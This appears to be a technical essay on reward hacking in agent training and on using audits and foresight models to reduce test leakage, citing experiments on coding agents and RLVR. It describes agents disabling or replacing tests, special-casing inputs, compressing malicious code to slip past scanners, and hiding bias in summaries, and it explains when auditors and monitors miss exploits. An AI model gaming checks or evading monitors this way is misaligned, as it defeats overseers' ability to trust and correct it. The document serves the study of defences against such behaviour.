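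Training produces many saved versions of a model, and the wrong measure can reverse which one looks best. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares a model trained on 860,000 examples with rollout labels to one trained on 264,000 examples with human labels for each step. When each model picked the best of eight solutions and was scored on the final answer, the rollout model was slightly ahead, at 65.9% against 64.9%. On finding the first mistake in a solution, it scored 40.1, against 56.5 for the model trained on human labels. The first measure doesn't penalize a model for picking a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning.

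The overseer should therefore choose a version of the model using audited episodes held out of training, and check the values of known setup actions separately. A hundred held-out episodes are too few to distinguish between dozens of similar versions, so in that case it's better to fix the length of training in advance, much as Wang and colleagues reported their final version although earlier ones scored slightly higher. The same applies to other settings, such as λ. To see whether the tests are affecting the choice, the overseer can compare the version that scores best on the tests with the one that scores best on the audited episodes.

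If the overseer bootstraps from an old foresight model that learned from test results, that model's errors enter the new training targets. In the billing example, suppose the old model predicts 0.85 for every step after the agent disables the tests. With λ = 0.95 and an audited label of 0, the target for step 6 is 0.34 × 0.85 ≈ 0.29. In a longer episode, it would be closer to 0.85. Starting from the old model's weights can also carry over its errors, especially on actions that appear in few audits.

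One check is to run the planned training with every audited label replaced by the same number, such as 0.5. The labels then contain no information about which actions are good, so the trained model should value all actions about equally. If it still values the setup action more than the others, that extra value comes from the old model. The fix is to start from a model that has never learned from the tests and use λ = 1.

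Developers often train only on episodes that pass the tests. Suppose that rewriting a module from scratch solves the task 10% of the time and otherwise fails the tests. Among the episodes that pass, rewriting looks almost perfect, even if every remaining label is an accurate audit. The filter also removes every honest solution that the tests rejected. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to give coding agents written advice. They kept its training examples whether or not the agent solved the task, because success depends more on the agent than on the critic.

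To find hidden filters, the overseer can compare the number of episodes containing each common action, and their pass rate, before and after every stage of data preparation. If the pass rate jumps, that stage selects on the test result, perhaps indirectly. For example, a rule that drops timed-out episodes mostly removes failures. The overseer should restore the missing episodes or, if only some of them are available, weight those to represent the rest.

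## Estimating how much leakage each labeling choice removes

Once the raw reward no longer affects other parts of training, the value a foresight model gives a setup action depends mainly on the training labels. Some labels remove nearly all of the leakage, while others take just as much effort to produce and still leave the setup action ranked first. The invented data set allows an exact comparison because it records which tasks the agent actually solved.

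### Two measures

The excess value of a setup action is the value it gets from the labels minus its true value. With test results as labels, the setup action gets a value of 0.85. Its true value is 0.05, so its excess value is 0.80. All of this excess is leakage, because the tests make no other mistakes on these episodes.

The lead of a setup action is its value minus the value of the honest alternative, here the episodes without the setup action. If the lead is positive, the foresight model steers the agent toward the setup action. The lead is 0.05 − 0.58 = −0.53 with true labels and 0.85 − 0.57 = +0.28 with test results.

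The overseer needs both measures. Removing a quarter of the leakage would lower the setup action's value to 0.65, and the agent would still choose it. Removing half would lower the value to 0.45 and reverse the ranking, but the remaining excess of 0.40 could still lead the agent to choose the setup action on tasks where honest work rarely succeeds.

| Labels | Setup action | Other episodes | Excess value | Lead | Audit cost |
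|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.80 | +0.28 | None |
| Test results, overwritten where audited | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.76 | +0.24 | $42,000 |
| Average correction (pass 0.85, fail 0.05) | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.68 | +0.22 | $42,000 |
| Average correction (inverted error rates) | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.80 | +0.36 | $42,000 |
| Audit-weighted test results | 0.05 on average | 0.58 on average | 0 on average | −0.53 on average | $42,000 |
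| Full audits | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0 | −0.53 | $840,000 |

The $42,000 pays for random audits of 5% of the episodes, about 500 in all. Overwriting the audited labels removes only 5% of the leakage. Replacing each pass with 0.85 reduces the excess value to 0.68 but hardly changes the lead over honest work, whose value also falls. Audit weighting removes all of the leakage on average, at a twentieth of the cost of full audits.

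An overseer draws only one sample of audits, so the result can differ from the average. The known setup action would rank first only if the auditors saw 13 or fewer of its exploits instead of the expected 40, and the chance of that is less than one in a million. The unnoticed setup action ranks first in the 8% of cases where the auditors see none of its 50 exploits. If they see just one, its value falls from 0.83 to 0.50, slightly below honest work.

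A real overseer doesn't know the true values, but can estimate an action's excess value by auditing a random sample of episodes that contain the action, then averaging the difference between each label and the auditor's verdict. These audits must be fresh, meaning that none of them influenced the labels. For test results and the known setup action, 50 such audits would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.06. The overseer can also replace the labels with the foresight model's predictions to estimate how much leakage remains after training.

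### How many exploits the auditors can miss

The last row of the table assumes auditors who never make a mistake. If they miss a share *m* of the exploits, an action with true value *V* and leakage *L* gets the value

$$V_{\text{audit}}=V+mL$$

With a 10% miss rate, both full audits and audit-weighted labels therefore leave a tenth of the leakage in place, and the setup action has a value of 0.13.

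The overseer can estimate the remaining leakage by planting exploits and measuring how many the auditors miss. If the auditors find exploits in 36 of 50 episodes and miss 10% of the planted ones, the true number is probably about 40. The four missed exploits add 4 / 50 = 0.08 to the action's value.

The setup action overtakes honest work when the miss rate exceeds

$$m^{*}=\frac{V_{\text{honest}}-V_{\text{setup}}}{L_{\text{setup}}-L_{\text{honest}}}=\frac{0.583-0.050}{0.800-0.011}\approx 0.68$$

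Both are worth about 0.59 when auditors miss 68% of the exploits, so auditors who catch only a third of them would still give the foresight model the right ranking.

This threshold is high because honest work in the example succeeds 58% of the time, so it doesn't show how accurate auditors must be in general. They need to be more accurate on harder tasks, where an agent has the most to gain from cheating. If honest work succeeds 10% of the time, the same formula gives a threshold of about 6%. A miss rate of 10% would then make the setup action the better choice, at 0.13 against 0.10 for honest work.

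The relevant miss rate is also the rate for the exploits that follow a particular action, not the average over all exploits. In the earlier example of planted exploits, auditors missed 5% of those that skip tests and 40% of those that recognize specific inputs. An action that always leads to the second kind would get a value of 0.40, which is higher than the value of honest work on any task that the agent solves less than 40% of the time. As training moves the agent toward the exploits that auditors miss, the average miss rate rises even if the auditors are just as careful.

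Auditors also lower the threshold when they reject honest work. If they wrongly reject 10% of real solutions, honest work loses more value than the setup action does, so the threshold falls from 68% to 61%.

### Projected audit correction

The nearest direct evidence comes from *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, which tests a method called projected audit correction. The method has no foresight model. It uses audits to change the agent's training updates directly, in five steps:

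1. The model answers some prompts, and the automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer.
2. Auditors check each accepted answer with a known probability ρ. An audited error counts as 1/ρ and everything else counts as 0, much as in the audit-weighted labels.
3. A program estimates two directions in which the model's parameters could move. The direction *g* raises the probability of acceptance fastest, and the direction *h* raises the probability of accepted errors fastest.
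4. The program removes from *h* the part that points along *g*:

$$v=h-\frac{g^{\top}h}{\lVert g\rVert^{2}}\,g$$

5. The model takes its ordinary training step, then a further step against *v* that is at least as long.

The fourth step is the projection. Without it, an update that makes accepted errors less likely could also make correct answers less likely, because both depend on the same parameters. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so the probability of acceptance is the probability of a correct answer plus the probability of an accepted error. A small update at a right angle to *g* leaves this sum unchanged, so if accepted errors become less likely, correct answers must become more likely by the same amount.

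The paper proves a bound on the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If *q*(0) is that share at the start, then after training for a time *t*

$$q(t)\le q_{\infty}+\bigl(q(0)-q_{\infty}\bigr)\,e^{-\lambda\kappa t},\qquad q_{\infty}=\frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}$$

Here λ is the strength of the correction, κ measures how effectively it can counteract errors, and *D* is the largest pressure toward errors from the checker's reward. The initial errors fade, but the bound still allows an error share of up to *q*<sub>∞</sub> for as long as the checker keeps rewarding errors. The proof assumes smooth training, exact audits that cover every error the model produces, and a checker that never rejects correct work.

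The researchers tested the method on the digit-replacement task with Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. Each prompt contained six digits and a table for replacing each digit with a pair of digits. The full answer had twelve digits, but the checker compared only two of them. The prompt also contained a hint with the correct last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was an exploit. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers so that it could already produce all three.

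| Training | Accepted by the checker | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Correction without projection, all audited | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Correction without projection, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% |

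Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. The projection helped early in training but made no lasting difference. When all accepted answers were audited, 85.0% of the answers were correct with the projection after five of the 20 training rounds, compared with 65.6% without it.

These results come from correcting a policy on a small task and do not test a foresight model. The model gave a single answer to each prompt, so no earlier step could set up an exploit. A program supplied exact audit verdicts, so the results do not show what happens when auditors miss errors. The model could also produce correct answers from the start, so training only had to make them more common. The results still provide transferable evidence that a random sample of audits, weighted by a known probability, can supply enough information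 to reverse reward hacking, even though most accepted answers keep their misleading reward.

Coverage mattered more in a simulation from the same paper, where a simple neural network chose among a fixed set of responses. The auditors could see only part of that set, the same part throughout training. When that part was small, accepted errors remained common. An audit program that never samples certain kinds of episodes would probably have a similar problem.

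### When every label is correct

Even auditors who make no mistakes judge only how an episode ended. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) reports that a model trained only on honest solutions became more likely to exploit tests.

GPT-4o-mini was asked to write short programs. Each prompt included a few test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating the wrong case as an exception. The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if that required such exceptions, and it did so in 28% of its answers. They then sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining exploits with the help of a language model. They found two or three more by hand. The final training set contained 146 honest solutions and the reasoning that led to them.

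The researchers deleted the instruction from the prompts before training the model on these solutions. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model exploited the tests significantly more often than the original model did. When the researchers left the instruction in, training on honest solutions made exploits less common.

The likely cause is the reasoning. It mentioned a test case in half of the honest solutions, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noted in 20% that one of the tests was wrong. In one example, the model considered working around the incorrect test, then wrote the correct program. Because the instruction had been removed, training taught the model to think about the tests without being asked to.

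The same training data increased exploits in GPT-4o but reduced them in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often exploited the tests before this training. In every model, deleting the instruction led to more exploits than keeping it. Because the effect also appeared in other models, it can't come entirely from hidden statistical traces that would affect only GPT-4o-mini.

Readers of the post raised several objections:

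- **The filter might change which problems remain.** If it mostly removes problems that are easy to exploit, the remaining reasoning could talk about exploits precisely where they are least useful. The researchers replied that with ten attempts per problem, they could often find an honest answer even to problems with many exploits.
- **The labels might not be perfect.** The researchers pointed to their manual checks and to a multiple-choice version of the task, where they saw the same effect without needing a language model to identify exploits.
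- **Training and testing differ after all.** The post emphasizes that both sets of problems come from the same source, but one commenter noted that training excludes every answer with an exploit and testing does not.
- **One comparison is unfair.** The post reports that deleting the instruction and training on honest solutions produced nearly as many exploits as ordinary training on nothing but exploits. But the ordinary training kept the instruction in its prompts, so the model could learn to exploit the tests only when told to.

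Commenters also asked for a run on the programs without the reasoning. The researchers agreed that this would be valuable. Until someone does it, the role of the reasoning is plausible but unproven. The researchers also think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models exploit tests.

A follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025), made the opposite change, training on prompts that were more permissive of misbehavior than the ones that produced the answers. This reduced several kinds of learned misbehavior, including deception and writing code only to pass the tests. Both the labels and the prompts attached to honest episodes can therefore matter, so an overseer should not remove instructions from old logs before training on them.

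A foresight model has some protection that GPT-4o-mini lacked in this experiment. The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini only on honest solutions, so its training data could not show that thinking about workarounds often leads to exploits. A foresight model trained on both successes and failures would assign such thoughts a lower value if they led to exploits more often than other thoughts did. But if they usually preceded honest work, the model would assign them the same value as any other useful step, and the agent could still develop a habit of thinking about workarounds.

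### Penalizing exploits or leaving them out

An overseer who finds an exploit can drop the episode from training or give it a low reward. Researchers compared these options by training Qwen3-4B on programming problems where, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, the model could replace the function that tested its program. Without any countermeasure, the model discovered this exploit within about 100 training steps and eventually exploited the tests on 79% of new problems. The original model had done so, or tried to, less than 0.1% of the time.

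The researchers tried several monitors for detecting exploits, with three training runs for each combination of monitor and response. With a perfect monitor, penalizing exploits kept their rate close to 0%, and dropping them kept it at 0.9%. Both groups of models also wrote better programs than models trained where the exploit was impossible, so removing exploits did not reduce capability here.

Some of the behavior remained even when the researchers used a perfect monitor to drop exploits from the training data. The model increasingly wrote correct programs that also replaced the test function. Because these programs were correct, they didn't count as exploits and received full reward, so the habit grew. Outcome labels don't capture these edits either, which is why the separate record of forbidden edits matters.

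Imperfect monitors worked better when flagged answers were penalized than when they were dropped. Across all accuracy levels, exploits rose above 20% in four of the runs that dropped flagged answers and in one of the runs that penalized them. A language model judge was right only about half the time, but it flagged 85–95% of the exploits, and penalties based on it still gave some protection. However, the trained models became worse at programming because the judge also penalized a lot of honest work. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose auditors, which need a low miss rate to suppress exploits and a low rate of false accusations to preserve ability.

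In one failed run, the penalty was simply too small. A correct program earned 3 points and proper formatting earned another 0.5. A detected exploit lost 3 points, leaving 0.5, which is what most honest failures received. But the monitor missed one exploit in ten, so an exploit earned on average

$$0.9\times 0.5+0.1\times 3.5=0.80$$

On a problem that the model could not solve, cheating paid better than an honest attempt. Audited labels have the same weakness if they give a detected exploit the same 0 as an ordinary failure. Suppose the overseer labels detected exploits −*x* instead. An action that always leads to an exploit then has the value *m* − (1 − *m*)*x*, which is below zero only if

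$$x>\frac{m}{1-m}$$

If auditors miss 10% of exploits, any label below about −0.11 for the caught exploits makes cheating worth less than certain failure. A label of −1, as in Heath's combination of two classifiers, does this as long as auditors miss fewer than half of the exploits. The model may still learn to hide its exploits. In the runs where exploits took over, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one of these runs, the model's answers grew much longer, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. There were too few of these runs to show that the model had learned to evade the monitors.

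### Plans that the overseer doesn't understand

Farquhar and colleagues object more generally to outcome-based approval. Training on outcomes can lead an agent to strategies that human experts can't understand, because it rewards any step that tends to precede a good result, whether or not anyone can explain why the step helps. A foresight model trained on audited labels also rewards such steps.

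According to the paper, a strategy that nobody understands can get a high reward for two reasons. It may be a good strategy that people had never found, like AlphaGo's 37th move, or it may have led to an unfamiliar situation in which the reward is wrong. The overseer can't assume that people will be able to tell which.

Auditors often can, however, because checking a result may be much easier than understanding the plan behind it. An auditor of the billing program can check whether an invoice with two refunds has the right total without knowing why the agent rewrote a module. The objection is therefore weak for tasks where any problem would show up in the result.

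It is much stronger when the method matters and the agent can hide it. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by emailing ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Even if nobody expected this, a basic scanner of outgoing code would probably catch it. But if the scanner's result is added to an ordinary training reward, the agent may learn to compress the code to get it past the scanner. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria. Under MONA, the agent has no reason to compress the code, because compression doesn't look useful to an overseer judging progress toward the goal.

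Audited labels could teach the agent to compress the code. The attack makes real money, so an auditor who looks only at the result would count the episode as a success. Suppose auditors also read the logs, and recognize 95% of the plain attacks but only 20% of the compressed ones. If every attack makes money, the audited labels give plain attacks an average value of 0.05 and compressed ones 0.80. The foresight model would then reward the agent for compressing the code, even though the only benefit of compression is that it fools the auditors.

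### The loan experiment as a test of audits

In the ransomware example, the auditors make mistakes. The loan experiment is a harder case, because an audit of outcomes could fail there even if every label were correct. The agent conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, and the decisions that followed matched the labels. An auditor who compared each decision with its label would confirm nearly all of them. The audited and automated labels would then agree, so neither measure of leakage would detect the problem.

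Reading the summary wouldn't help much either. The warning about the English teacher's finances was true, and a careful loan officer might well have rejected the application because of it. The problem appears only when you compare the summary with the Welsh version, because you can't tell from one summary what the agent would have written about somebody else.

The counterfactual test can distinguish an agent that decides by cash flow from one that decides by nationality. An agent that decides only by cash flow should average 0.4 both before and after the auditor changes the nationality. The average for an agent that decides only by nationality would fall from 1 to −1, because every decision would contradict its label. A language model's decisions can vary from run to run, so the auditor should repeat both versions several times before attributing a changed decision to nationality.

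An overseer could build this test into the audited label by counting an episode as a success only if the decision is correct and doesn't change with nationality. A foresight model trained on such labels would give low values to summaries that reveal nationality through their tone. Comparing many applicants with similar finances but different nationalities could also expose the bias without rerunning the agent.

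Both methods require someone to suspect nationality. If the agent had used the applicant's age instead, a test that changed only nationality would have missed it. Counterfactual tests therefore extend an audit only to forbidden influences that someone can name and change. Helff and colleagues used this kind of test when they renamed the trains to expose false rules.

### Whether audits can suffice

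The main reply to Farquhar and colleagues is that audits remove the exploits people can recognize while still letting the model learn from outcomes. MONA limits the agent to plans that the overseer expects to work. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent would be unlikely to find anything like AlphaGo's move 37 and will, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than an ordinary agent. A foresight model trained on audited outcomes can reward a surprising step after training on cases where it succeeded.

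The experiments support this reply for exploits that auditors reliably recognize. With exact audits, the digit-replacement model got nearly every answer right, and Qwen3-4B became better at programming when trained with perfect monitoring than when trained where no exploit was possible. Neither experiment compares audits with MONA on the same task, so the difference in capability has been argued for but not measured.

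The reply depends on the conditions Farquhar and colleagues give for patching, which is their term for noticing bad behavior and then changing the reward. The overseer must be able to tell that something went wrong. The developers must be able to correct it without ruining the agent, replace the agent already in use, and do both before serious harm occurs. Auditing during training makes the last two conditions easier to meet, because the agent may not yet be in use. It doesn't ensure that the overseer can tell when something went wrong, and the other conditions depend on that.

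The MONA paper's advice to try monitoring before MONA leaves considerable room for audits. The paper makes an exception for safety properties where the overseer can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. A missed exploit in a billing program costs some money and may be discovered later, but missing an agent's attempt to disable its own monitoring could also keep the overseer from discovering later failures. A miss rate of a few percent may then be unacceptable, even if the foresight model ranks every action correctly.

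The overseer can also combine the two approaches, for example by setting the approval for an action to the lower of the overseer's own prediction and the audited foresight model's. The agent would then earn little for a setup action that the overseer considers useless, even if the auditors missed every exploit that followed it. It would also earn little for a step that looks useful but usually fails in practice. But an overseer who underrates a brilliant move would again prevent the agent from learning it, so this rule makes most sense for actions that could cause serious harm, such as changing permissions or editing the monitoring code. For ordinary steps, the overseer can use the foresight model alone as long as auditors still catch enough planted exploits.
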